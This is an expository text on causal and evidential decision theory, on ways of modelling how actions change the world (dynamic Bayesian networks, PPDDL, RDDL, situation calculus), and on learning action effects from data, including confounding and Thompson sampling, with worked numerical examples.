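Suppose the kitten scratches one in ten of the people who pet it, purely by chance, and a scratch lowers the value of the outcome by 2. There are still only two cases, infected and healthy. Petting is worth 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × (−11) = −9.2 in the infected case and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 in the healthy case. The average is −4.2, so petting is still better than leaving the kitten alone, which is worth −5.

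In all these versions, the agent asks what would happen, which is not quite the same as asking what its act would cause. Gallow discusses an example by Brian Hedden in which you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock at it. If you throw too, your rock will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would then cause the breakage, and you might have to pay for it. But the window will break whatever you do, so throwing gains you nothing and takes some effort. An agent that credits an act with every good effect it causes, even those that would have happened anyway, will do a lot of unnecessary work.

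### Moving probability between worlds

Howard Sobel and James Joyce based their versions of CDT on *imaging*, a way of revising probabilities that Lewis had described in 1976. When an agent conditions on petting the kitten, it discards every world where it doesn't pet and scales up the rest. When it images on petting, it moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where it does pet, and petting does not change whether the agent is infected. The table leaves out the scratches:

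| World | Original probability | Conditioning on petting | Imaging on petting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, pets | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Infected, doesn't pet | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, pets | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Healthy, doesn't pet | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With the scratches included, a world without petting again has no single nearest petting world, because there is one with a scratch and one without. We therefore divide its probability between the two according to the chance of a scratch. Of the 0.1 for "infected, doesn't pet", 0.09 goes to the world where the agent is infected and pets unharmed, and 0.01 goes to the world where it is infected and gets scratched.

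Spreading probability by the chances always gives the CDT formula, provided that the state and the act together fix the chance of each outcome. Take all the worlds w in which the hidden state is s. Each of them sends a share P(o | s, a) of its probability to outcome o, and none of its probability moves to a different hidden state. The total that reaches o from these worlds is

Σ P(w) × P(o | s, a) = P(s) × P(o | s, a)

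because the probabilities of the worlds in s add up to P(s). Adding up over the hidden states gives Σₛ P(s) × P(o | s, a), which is P(o | do(a)).

Gallow proves a general version of this result and uses it to argue that the founders of CDT disagreed less than they seemed to. The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities match the chances, which may fail if the agent has reliable news from the future. It also assumes that the chances exist, which Joyce doubted, asking how likely it is that a child you never had would have become a dentist. The facts may not determine an answer, and in such cases he required only that the agent's probability stay within the limits set by the chances that do exist. Even when there are hypotheses, Lewis's formula conditions on the act within each one, while Sobel's uses imaging throughout. *The Faulty Signal Problem* presents cases in which the two formulas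 give different answers and argues that Sobel's is the better account of deliberation.

### Good news and good results

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is the classic form of EDT, saw no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news that one had performed it, since "you make the news". *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* replies that giving yourself good news usually improves the world too, but in Newcomb's problem it makes things worse. A person who takes only one box gets excellent news about its contents but gives up $1,000. A defender of EDT can answer that if an act is more likely in one hidden state than in another, performing it gives the agent evidence about the state, and it seems odd to ignore that evidence because the connection is not causal.

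EDT is also simpler, because it leaves out causation. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy, and that it would be convenient to keep causation out of a model of rational choice. But an agent that wants to change the world can hardly do without some idea of which parts its actions will change.

The most popular argument against CDT is that its followers end up poorer. With the predictor described above, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Everyone who found a million in the opaque box could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and everyone who left with $1,000 would have left with nothing by taking only the opaque box, which was empty. Sobel held that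 this remains true even if the predictor is certain to be right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of CDT can also admit that it would be rational to become the kind of person who takes one box, if there is time to do so before the prediction. A rational agent may then have reason to make itself act irrationally later, which is part of the problem of planning one's own later choices.

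Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its followers "win", meaning get the most utility. They conclude that CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, that EDT fails with the kitten, and that neither theory can be the final answer. But they apply the test differently in the two problems. People who leave the kitten alone get −2 on average, compared with −7 for people who pet it, just as people who take one box are richer on average. EDT wins both times if we compare groups, while CDT wins both times if we ask what a given person could have gained by acting differently.

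Someone who wants to take one box and also pet the kitten needs a reason to treat the two correlations differently. One possible reason is that the predictor responds to how the agent makes decisions, while the parasite does not. The CDT formula cannot express this difference because it represents both the predictor's guess and the parasite as a hidden state, so environments that respond to a policy require a richer model.

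Two recent arguments for CDT don't depend on intuitions about Newcomb's problem. The encyclopedia reports a proof by Andrew Bacon that only CDT maximises the expected value of how things will actually turn out, and one by Michael Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information. The second raises a practical worry about EDT, since an agent who follows it may avoid free information if looking would be evidence of a worse outcome. These proofs will persuade only those who already accept their assumptions about how actual value or free information should count.

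### The tickle defence

CDT and EDT agree once the agent knows the hidden state. If a blood test finds the parasite, the agent gets −9 for petting the kitten and −10 for not petting it. If the test is clear, the payoffs are 1 and 0. Either way, the agent should pet the kitten under both theories. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent can often get the same benefit from introspection. If the parasite affects behaviour only by making its hosts want to pet cats, the agent can notice the desire before acting on it. This argument is called the *tickle defence*, after the inner sensation that is supposed to reveal the parasite.

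To see how it works, suppose that infected people feel an urge to pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Whether people then pet it depends only on whether they feel the urge, though some resist it and some pet the kitten without it. An agent that feels the urge has a 0.8 probability of infection, and what it does next is no further evidence either way. The urge *screens off* the act from the parasite:

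| | Feels the urge | Doesn't feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of infection | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| EDT value of petting | −7 | −1 |
| EDT value of not petting | −8 | −2 |

Petting is now better by 1 in both columns, so it is the better choice under EDT as well as CDT. The original calculation was wrong because it applied statistics for a whole population to an agent that has more information about itself than those statistics include.

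The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has any evidence its choice could provide about the prediction, so under EDT it should take both boxes. EDT then can't be defended on the grounds that it makes people rich.

Not every agent has the self-knowledge that the defence requires. Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also advise people who don't know their own desires or don't act on them. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires but not how they lead to a choice, so the choice could still reveal something. Eells answered with a version of the defence in which the agent keeps updating its beliefs as it deliberates. More recently, Simon Huttegger developed this approach for Newcomb's problem, but found that the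 theories can still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

That exception covers the standard story about a very good predictor, and it could easily cover a program whose designers can inspect it in ways that it can't inspect itself. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, rejects the claim that the tickle defence makes CDT superfluous. Sobel went further and argued that even when EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason. The defence is most useful as advice to the modeler to put everything the agent knows about itself into the model before applying either theory.

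Another attempt to reconcile the theories treats the agent's options as interventions from the start. An intervention has no causes inside the model, so it should be independent of everything except its effects. The agent could then condition on its act without learning anything about the parasite. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that this can fail if the agent already has evidence about the act's effects. Suppose you know before choosing in Newcomb's problem that you will leave with either $1,000 or $1,000,000. Taking both boxes would then show that the opaque one was empty, even if you decided by tossing a coin.

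### Hidden state or chance?

CDT treats the hidden state and chance differently, so its advice can depend on where the modeler puts the uncertainty. In the kitten problem, suppose the modeler leaves out the parasite and records only that people who pet the kitten fall ill with probability 0.8 and people who don't fall ill with probability 0.2. There is now only one hidden state, with probability 1, and illness is a chance event that follows the act. CDT gives these values:

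- Pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Don't pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

These figures match EDT's, so CDT now recommends against petting too. EDT's recommendation hasn't changed, because it depends only on the probabilities of acts and outcomes, which are the same in both models. Everitt and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten this way, with a single hidden state, and that CDT and EDT then always agree.

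The reversal comes from the model, not from CDT's arithmetic. A model that leaves out the parasite represents petting as a cause of illness, and if petting did cause illness, the agent would be right to avoid it. Records of who petted kittens and who fell ill fit both models equally well, so a modeler who treats the observed frequencies as effects of the act assumes, without noticing, that petting causes illness.

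The opposite mistake is to put something into the state that the act does influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redraws Newcomb's problem with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Once the prediction is in place, the agent's choice determines whether it is right, so a modeler applying CDT should not use a probability of 0.99 for "right" in both rows. Doing so would make one box worth 990,000 and both worth 11,000, and CDT would appear to favor taking one box. If the probability that the predictor foresaw one box is 0.5, either choice would make the prediction right with probability 0.5, and the values are 500,000 and 501,000 again. Lewis also warned that if the modeler defines each state by the agent's final utility,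 every act has the same expected utility and the table is useless.

Everitt and colleagues called it an open question whether there is a general principle for dividing uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. Gallow has since supplied part of an answer, in a proof meant to show that Lewis and Skyrms agree. The proof covers any division into states that meets two conditions. Each state, together with each act, must fix the chances at the moment of choice, and the agent's probabilities given the state and the act must equal those chances. If two divisions meet these conditions and one is a finer version of the other, CDT gives every act the same value under both.

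The model with the parasite passes this test. The model without it fails, because the agent either has the parasite or doesn't by the time it meets the kitten, so its chance of illness is already 1 or 0. The figure of 0.8 measures ignorance about something that has already happened. A modeler can therefore add harmless detail to the hidden state, such as the colour of the kitten's collar, but can't leave out the parasite.

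This constraint is real, but the modeler can apply it only after working out which facts are settled and which are still open to chance, and no set of probabilities for acts and outcomes contains that information. The modeler also can't build the hidden state by listing, one at a time, the things that the agent can't influence. In Gallow's example, two photons are heading for a filter that lets a horizontally polarised photon through with chance 0.9 and a vertically polarised one with chance 0.1. One option gives both photons the same polarisation, with equal chances of horizontal and vertical. The other gives them opposite polarisations. Each photon gets through with chance 0.5 under either option, so the agent has no control over whether either one gets through. But the chance that both get through is 0.41 under the first option and 0.09 under the second.

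## Writing down how actions change the world

Gallow's two options give each photon the same chance of getting through, so a model that recorded each photon separately would make the options look alike. A transition model, written P(s′ | s, a) with s′ for the next state, can have the same problem. The modeler has to record which effects occur together while keeping the model small enough to use.

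Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, describe an office robot that brings its user coffee. In a simplified version, the robot has a cup and tries to hand it over. The user gets it with probability 0.8, the robot spills it with probability 0.1, and the robot keeps hold of it with probability 0.1. The state has two yes/no features, whether the robot has coffee and whether the user has coffee. A *transition table* has a row for each state before the act and a column for each state after it:

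| Who has coffee before | Robot only after | User only after | Both after | Neither after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| User only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the user already has a cup, so the next state is the same whether the second cup reaches the user or the floor.

A table like this is adequate only if the present state has the *Markov property*, meaning that it includes everything about the past that would help predict the future. If the robot's grip weakens with every attempt, the number of attempts belongs in the state.

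With two yes/no features, there are 4 states, and the table for a single act has 16 entries. With twenty features, there are 2²⁰ states (about a million), and the table has 2⁴⁰ entries (about 10¹²). Nobody could fill in such a table, and a program would struggle to store it.

### Factored models

Most of those trillion numbers are redundant. The weather doesn't affect whether the robot spills the coffee, but the full table repeats the coffee probabilities for every kind of weather.

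A *dynamic Bayesian network*, which Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa proposed in 1989, avoids this. The modeler draws every feature twice, once for the present and once for the next moment, and draws arrows to each new value from the old values that influence it. Each new value xᵢ′ gets a small table of its own, and the transition probability is the product of the matching entries:

P(s′ | s, a) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ′ | parents of xᵢ′, a)

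A yes/no feature with three yes/no parents needs 2³ = 8 numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. Twenty such features need 160 numbers per action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the field, gives an example with 400 states. The full table for moving a robot to the next room would have 160,000 entries, while the network needs 66.

The saving comes partly from having few parents and partly from assuming that, given the old state, the new values are independent of one another. With the independence assumption alone, even if every new value depended on all twenty old ones, the network would need 20 × 2²⁰ numbers, or about 21 million, which is still far below a trillion.

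For the coffee, that assumption is false. If only the robot has coffee, then after the attempt the user has it with probability 0.8 and the robot has it with probability 0.1. Multiplying these as though they were independent gives the wrong distribution:

| Who has coffee after | Correct probability | Product of separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| User only | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.18 |
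| Robot only | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0 | 0.08 |

In this model, one cup of coffee turns into two 8 per cent of the time, and a planner designed to maximise the amount of coffee would exploit this.

The usual fix is to add an arrow between the two new values, here from the user's to the robot's. If the user had no coffee before and has some now, the probability that the robot still has its cup is 0. If the user still has none, the probability is 0.5. The robot's new value also needs an arrow from the user's *old* value, because if the user already had coffee, having it now is not evidence about the handover.

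Another repair adds a variable for the event itself, with the values "delivered", "spilled" and "kept", and lets it determine both new features. Both repairs work well when few effects are correlated. If every new value can depend on all the others, the network may need about as many numbers as the full table.

### What an act leaves alone

The network still needs a table for each feature that an act does not affect, to record that the feature stays the same. With 30 acts and 20 features, there are 600 pairs of act and feature, each with its own table. If each act changes two features, 540 of those tables record only that a feature stays the same.

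In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes drew attention to the *frame problem*, which is how to express what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. *Planning and decision theory* (Haddawy and Rendell, 1990) gives the example of a robot that moves blocks. An early planner that worked by proving theorems needed separate statements that moving a block does not change its size or the colour of another block, and the number of such statements made the planner extremely inefficient.

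STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, solved the problem with a convention. Its description of an action lists the conditions for performing it, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and everything else is assumed to stay the same. Haddawy and Rendell point out that STRIPS therefore can't represent events outside the agent's control.

In a stochastic world, things the agent leaves alone may still change. Coffee gets cold, and a robot may drop a key while doing something else. *Action Networks* (2013) therefore includes a standard model of how features persist when no action influences them.

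*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) distinguishes the frame problem from two related ones. The *ramification problem* is how to avoid listing every indirect effect of an action, such as the new location of each paper in a moved briefcase. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the conditions required for an action to have its normal effect. *A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* (2013) deals with the missing conditions by making all effects probabilistic. The coffee robot's 0.1 chance of keeping the cup can cover a jammed gripper, a distracted user and causes the modeler hasn't thought of.

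This is convenient, but it can mislead an agent that retries a failed action. If each attempt to let go of the cup fails independently with probability 0.1, the robot will still have the cup after two attempts with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If instead one robot in ten has a jammed gripper and the others never fail, the probability is 0.1. The jam is a hidden state, and an agent that treats it as independent chance will underestimate the probability of failing twice by a factor of ten.

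### Lists of joint effects

Probabilistic STRIPS keeps the old convention but gives each act several possible lists of changes, with a probability for each. Younes and Littman's language PPDDL, which they designed for the 2004 planning competition, uses the same idea. In PPDDL, the handover looks like this:

```
(:action hand-over
  :effect (when (robot-has)
    (probabilistic
      0.8 (and (user-has) (not (robot-has)))
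      0.1 (not (robot-has)))))
```

The remaining probability of 0.1 is assigned to an empty list, which means nothing changes. Because each list describes a complete joint effect, no outcome can duplicate the coffee, and the modeler does not have to mention facts the action doesn't affect, such as the weather.

Lists are awkward when effects are independent. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes a robot that sprays ten parts, with a 0.9 probability of painting each one successfully. A network needs ten numbers to represent this, while a single set of lists needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists, one for each combination of painted and unpainted parts.

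*A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013) shows that the same growth occurs even when the robot only waits. If each of n features may change independently during the wait, Poole's representation needs one rule per feature, while probabilistic STRIPS needs a list for every combination of features that might change. If the changes are not independent, Poole's representation can also grow exponentially, because the number of probabilities to specify does.

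Poole's objection applies when a single list must describe the whole result of an act. It mostly doesn't apply to PPDDL, where an act can have several separate probabilistic effects, so painting ten parts takes ten short clauses. Younes and colleagues explain that, once the objects in a problem are known, PPDDL can represent the same problems as dynamic Bayesian networks without exponential growth. To translate an act with correlated effects, they add a variable that records which outcome occurred, similar to the event variable for the coffee.

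Keeping only the likeliest outcome from a list can also lead to bad decisions. Poole (1998) points out in *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans* that a planner that does this will never recommend wearing a seat belt, because a seat belt is slightly inconvenient on a normal journey and the planner has left out the possibility of an accident.

### One equation for each feature

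PPDDL describes one act at a time, so an event that can happen during any act, such as the arrival of mail, has to appear in every description. RDDL, which Scott Sanner introduced in 2010, has one equation for each feature instead. The handover becomes:

```
delivered  = if (hand-over ^ robot-has)
             then Bernoulli(0.8) else false;
spilled    = if (hand-over ^ robot-has ^ ~delivered)
             then Bernoulli(0.5) else false;
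user-has'  = user-has | delivered;
robot-has' = robot-has ^ ~delivered ^ ~spilled;
```

Here ^ means "and", | means "or", ~ means "not", and a prime marks the next value. Bernoulli(0.8) is true with probability 0.8. The robot spills half of the cups it fails to deliver, which gives the original spill probability of 0.1. The variables "delivered" and "spilled" exist only to connect the two effects.

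Outside events are easy to add in RDDL. In an example from pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, the documentation of a widely used RDDL simulator, a person waiting for an elevator keeps waiting until an elevator opens its doors to go up, and if nobody is waiting, a new person arrives with a certain probability. A single equation covers both cases, whatever the elevators do. Sanner's *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL* (2014) lists independent effects and any number of simultaneous actions among the things the language was built to describe.

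However, RDDL has no rule that unmentioned features stay the same, so the modeler must write an equation for each one, even if it is only raining' = raining. The modeler can also easily write two separate Bernoulli draws for what is one event in the world, which brings back the multiplying coffee error. Adding an action is easier in PPDDL, where the modeler writes one new block, than in RDDL, where the modeler must change the equation of every feature the action affects.

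### Letting nature choose

The *situation calculus* is a logical language in which do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing act a in situation s. In the 1990s Raymond Reiter, building on earlier work, gave a compact solution to the frame problem for acts whose outcomes don't involve chance. For each feature, the modeler writes a rule that covers every way the feature can become true and every way it can stay true. The rule determines whether the feature is true after any act, including acts that don't affect it.

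To add chance, Boutilier, Reiter and Price, in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs*, use a version of the calculus with stochastic actions. The agent chooses "hand over", and nature then picks one of several actions whose effects are certain. If the robot has coffee, nature picks "deliver" with probability 0.8, "spill" with probability 0.1 and "keep" with probability 0.1. If it has none, nature always picks "keep". The rules contain no probabilities:

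- The user has coffee in do(a, s) if a is "deliver" or the user has coffee in s.
- The robot has coffee in do(a, s) if it has coffee in s and a is neither "deliver" nor "spill".

The same few rules can describe an office of any size if they use variables for people, cups and rooms. But each of nature's actions specifies one complete joint effect, so in this basic form, spraying ten parts would again require 1,024 of them.

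Poole's *independent choice logic* splits up nature's part. According to Poole (1997), in *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, nature makes independent choices with known probabilities, and a logic program works out what follows. For the coffee, nature chooses delivered(S), spilled(S) or kept(S) in each situation S, with the usual probabilities, and the program is:

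```
user_has(do(hand_over, S))  ← robot_has(S) and delivered(S)
user_has(do(A, S))          ← user_has(S)
robot_has(do(hand_over, S)) ← robot_has(S) and kept(S)
robot_has(do(A, S))         ← robot_has(S) and A ≠ hand_over
```

Under the last rule, the robot keeps its coffee during any other act. To allow for accidents, we add the condition keeps_hold(S) and give it a probability. Acts have no preconditions in Poole's framework, so the robot can attempt a handover even when it is unsure whether it has a cup.

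Poole's main example is a robot that needs a key to enter a lab. The door is locked with probability 0.9. The key is in room 101 with probability 0.7 if the door is locked and 0.2 if it isn't. The robot falls with probability 0.1 whenever it passes the stairs. It starts with resources worth 200, gets 1,000 for reaching the lab and loses 1,000 if it falls. Under one plan, it passes the stairs on the way to room 101, using 10 of its resources. If it falls there, the utility is 200 − 10 − 1,000 = −810 wherever the key is. The fall alone determines the utility of a group of possible worlds with total probability 0.1, so the program doesn't need to list them.

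All of these forms require probabilities that the modeler may not have. *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003) gives the example of a robot that reaches for two objects in the same place and will pick up one of them, with unknown probabilities for each. The paper's language therefore lets the modeler assign a probability to a *set* of possible states without dividing it among them. This avoids inventing a 50 per cent chance for each object, but the agent may then be able to calculate only a range of expected utilities, which may not be enough to decide what to do.

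### Fixing the noise

Poole's logic keeps chance apart from its consequences. Once we know nature's choices, everything else follows. The general form of this idea is a function:

s′ = f(s, a, u)

Here u is random noise that is independent of the state and of how the agent chooses its act. If the noise also influenced the act, it would be a confounder, and the modeler would have to treat it as a hidden state. For the handover, let u be a random number between 0 and 1. The robot delivers the coffee if u is below 0.8, spills it if u is between 0.8 and 0.9, and keeps it otherwise. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the total probability of the values of u that lead to s′.

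Any transition table can be written this way, usually in many ways. Suppose the robot could instead put the cup on the user's desk, which works with probability 0.7. Here are two functions that fit:

| | Handing over works if | Using the desk works if |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | u < 0.8 | u < 0.7 |
| Function B | u < 0.8 | u ≥ 0.3 |

The two functions give the same transition probabilities but can give different outcomes for an act that wasn't taken. To find that outcome, we find the noise values that fit what happened, replace the act, and run the function again with those values. If the robot tried to hand over the cup and failed, the noise u was at least 0.8. Choosing the desk instead would also have failed under function A, but it would have worked under function B.

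As with the exam, no number of trials can show whether A or B is right, because the robot can't try both acts on the same occasion. Knowing the mechanism can help. If both methods fail when somebody bumps into the robot, A is closer to the truth. If handing over fails only when the user is busy typing, and the desk is always clear at those times, B is closer. But if the modeler can observe the bump or the typing, it is better to include that in the state.

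The rules in Poole's logic also determine answers to such questions, even if the modeler didn't intend them to. In his robot example, a single random choice in each situation determines whether the robot would fall on the stairs. If it falls on the way to one room, the model implies that it would also have fallen on the way to any other room past the same stairs. Giving each destination its own random choice would leave every transition probability unchanged but reverse some of these answers.

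Functions with noise also help when comparing acts by simulation, because the modeler can use the same random numbers for both acts. With separate random numbers, the difference in success between one handover and one use of the desk has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37. With function A and the same u for both, the results differ only when u is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and about a quarter as many runs give the same precision. With function B, using the same u would raise the variance from 0.37 to 0.49.

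All of these functions give the right average, so the modeler can choose the most convenient one for this purpose. But to say what would have happened after a different act, the modeler needs the function that matches the world.

### Simulators in current use

Planning researchers now write most of their shared test problems that involve chance in RDDL, the language used in the probabilistic planning competitions of 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2023. According to the website of the 2023 competition, *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track*, its software turns an RDDL description into a simulator without further programming. A planner can use the RDDL equations directly or just sample next states from the simulator. JaxPlan, a planner built on the same software, improves a plan by calculating how small changes to it would affect the result. It needs the noise as a separate input because it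 can't calculate these effects through a random draw.

Simulators that learn from data rarely have equations a person could read. Dreamer, a reinforcement learning program whose third version appeared in *Nature* in 2025, compresses what it observes into discrete variables. It predicts a probability distribution for each variable from its memory and its last action, then samples the next values from those distributions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a video world frame by frame as the user moves through it. No rule in it guarantees that a room stays the same while the user looks away, so it has to learn to solve the frame problem from examples. When Genie 3 came out, the company reported that its worlds stayed largely consistent for a few minutes.

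A modeler can easily run such a simulator twice from the same random seed, the number that determines all of its random draws, and change only the act. The simulator's result for what would have happened under the new act depends on how the program turns random numbers into events, which is how functions A and B differ. If the new act uses one more random number than the old one, every later draw shifts by one place, and events unrelated to the act can come out differently. Giving each event at each time its own random number prevents this shift, but it doesn't show that the function is the right one.

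## Learning the effects of actions from experience

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities in its transition model can estimate them by counting outcomes. If the coffee robot tries to deliver 400 cups and the user receives 320, the estimated probability of delivery is 320 / 400 = 0.8. With n independent attempts, the typical error of such an estimate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true probability. Using 0.8 for p gives an error of about 0.02, and halving it would take four times as many attempts.

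Counting can mislead a robot that learns from a record of someone else's acts. Suppose a human assistant has made 1,000 deliveries. When the user was typing, the assistant usually handed the cup over, to make sure the user noticed it. When the user was free, the assistant usually left it on the desk. The record shows how often the user got the coffee:

| | Handed over | Left on the desk |
|---|---|---|
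| User free | 95 of 100 | 340 of 400 |
| User typing | 260 of 400 | 55 of 100 |
| All deliveries | 355 of 500 (0.71) | 395 of 500 (0.79) |

Handing over worked better by 0.1 in both situations, but the totals favour the desk. The user's typing is a confounder, because it influenced the assistant's choice and also made every delivery harder. To remove its effect, we weight each situation by how often it occurs, and ignore how often the assistant combined it with each act. The user was typing half the time, so

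- Hand over: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8
- Use the desk: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.7

This is the formula for P(o | do(a)) from the kitten problem, with recorded frequencies in place of known probabilities. Statisticians call it the *back-door adjustment*. It requires a record of every confounder and examples of both acts in each situation. If the assistant had never used the desk while the user was typing, more records of the same kind would not help. The assistant also shouldn't adjust for anything the act changes, such as whether the user looked up, because that could remove part of the effect from the estimate.

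If nobody recorded the typing, the robot can choose how to make each delivery by tossing a coin. The coin is independent of what the user is doing, so P(s | a) = P(s), and conditioning on the act gives the same answer as intervening. This removes the bias from all confounders, including those nobody has thought of. With 500 deliveries of each kind, the typical error in the difference between the two success rates is about 0.027, well below the true difference of 0.1.

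A robot that chooses by a fixed rule doesn't need to flip a coin if it records everything the rule depends on. But it still has to vary its choices. If it always hands the cup over when its camera shows idle hands, it never learns how well putting the cup on the desk works at those times.

### The prize and the frog

Many programs, including language models, first learn to predict what people do and then act on those predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that this can fail even when every prediction about people is correct. In its example, one of two boxes, picked with equal probability, contains a prize worth 1, and the other contains a frog worth −1. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. A model learns from a record of which boxes the expert opened and what was inside, but the record leaves out what the expert knew.

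The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, as its prediction of the expert suggests. It then uses the same statistics to predict what it will find. Write θ for the box with the prize. In the record, opening box 1 always meant that θ was 1, so conditioning on the choice gives

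P(prize | a = 1) = 1

The same is true of box 2, so the model is certain of success whichever box it picks. Intervening leaves the probability of θ at 1/2 for each box, and therefore

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

The error also occurs when the expert is imperfect. If the expert is right 80 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 that the prize is in the box the expert opens. The model would assign a probability of 0.8 to getting the prize, but its real chance would still be 0.5.

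Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. CDT and EDT need not disagree about it. As in the tickle defence, the mistake is to apply statistics about one group, here experts, to a choice that came about in a different way. (Whether an agent can ever learn about the world from its own acts is a separate dispute, which concerns agents that are part of the world they model.)

Once the model has seen an outcome o, the two ways of treating its act lead to different beliefs about θ:

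P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) × P(a | θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) × P(o | θ′, a)

The sums run over all possible values θ′. Intervening drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken action a. An expert's choice of action is good evidence about θ, but the model's own choice provides none, so the model should learn from the action's consequences and not from the choice itself.

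Opening a box settles the question immediately, so the delusion does more damage when outcomes are noisy. Ortega and colleagues also tried a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers that pay out at random. The best of five levers pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1.

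Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. That outcome is a third as likely if lever 3 is the best as it is if another lever is, so the probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. But a model that conditions on its own choice also multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the odds double and the probability rises to 1/3. A win would multiply the odds by 18. Every pull therefore makes the lever look better against each of the others, whether the model wins or not.

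Lever 1 was the best, but in one published run, a model that conditioned on its acts pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In a second run it settled mostly on lever 2, and it found lever 1 only in the third. When the model treated its acts as interventions, it chose lever 1 in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs.

### Thompson sampling

The model that intervenes chooses its next act a′ from this distribution:

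P(a′ | do(a), o) = Σ P(a′ | θ) × P(θ | do(a), o)

This is an average of what experts would do under each hypothesis, weighted by how probable the hypothesis is. The agent can easily sample an act from this average by drawing one value of θ from its current beliefs and then doing what an expert who knew that value would do. This procedure is called *Thompson sampling*. If the expert always pulls the best lever, the agent pulls each lever with exactly the probability that it is the best one. After one failure with lever 3, that probability is 1/13 for lever 3 and 3/13 for each of the others.

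Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson. Ortega and Braun (2013) describe the problem he studied in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*. Thompson wanted to find out which of two drugs was better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Choosing by coin toss would keep giving the worse drug to half of them. Thompson proposed giving each drug in proportion to the current probability that it was the better one, so that a drug that did badly by chance at first would still be tried again. These choices depend on past results but on nothing else about the patients, so an investigator who has those results can estimate the drugs' effects without confounding.

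The derivation shows that Thompson sampling is the right way to imitate an expert whose knowledge the agent lacks, but not that imitation is the best way to learn. Suppose the agent in the prize-or-frog problem can give up 0.1 of its reward to look inside a box before choosing. Looking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while guessing is worth 0. The expert never looks because it doesn't need to, so an agent that imitates the expert won't look either. Ortega and Braun accept that Thompson sampling can fall short of the best policy, and defend it partly because the best policy usually takes too much computation to find.

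### Training on one's own acts

To treat its acts as interventions, the model needs to know the causal structure, which a plain record of acts and outcomes does not contain. Ortega and colleagues instead change the training so that the model learns the right predictions directly. For the two boxes, each round has four steps:

1. The trainer hides the prize at random and tells the expert, but not the model.
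2. The model states how likely the expert is to open each box, then draws its own choice from those probabilities.
3. The expert reveals which box was the right one to open. The model's error is −log of the probability it gave to that box. This is the *counterfactual* error signal, since the expert doesn't actually open anything.
4. The model opens the box it drew, after predicting what is inside. Its error is −log of the probability it gave to the actual contents. This is the *factual* error signal.

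The model's choices are now unrelated to the prize, so it finds a frog half the time and learns to expect that rate. In longer tasks, the model continues from the results of its own actions rather than the expert's. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model learns to make predictions that treat all its past actions as interventions and all its past observations as evidence.

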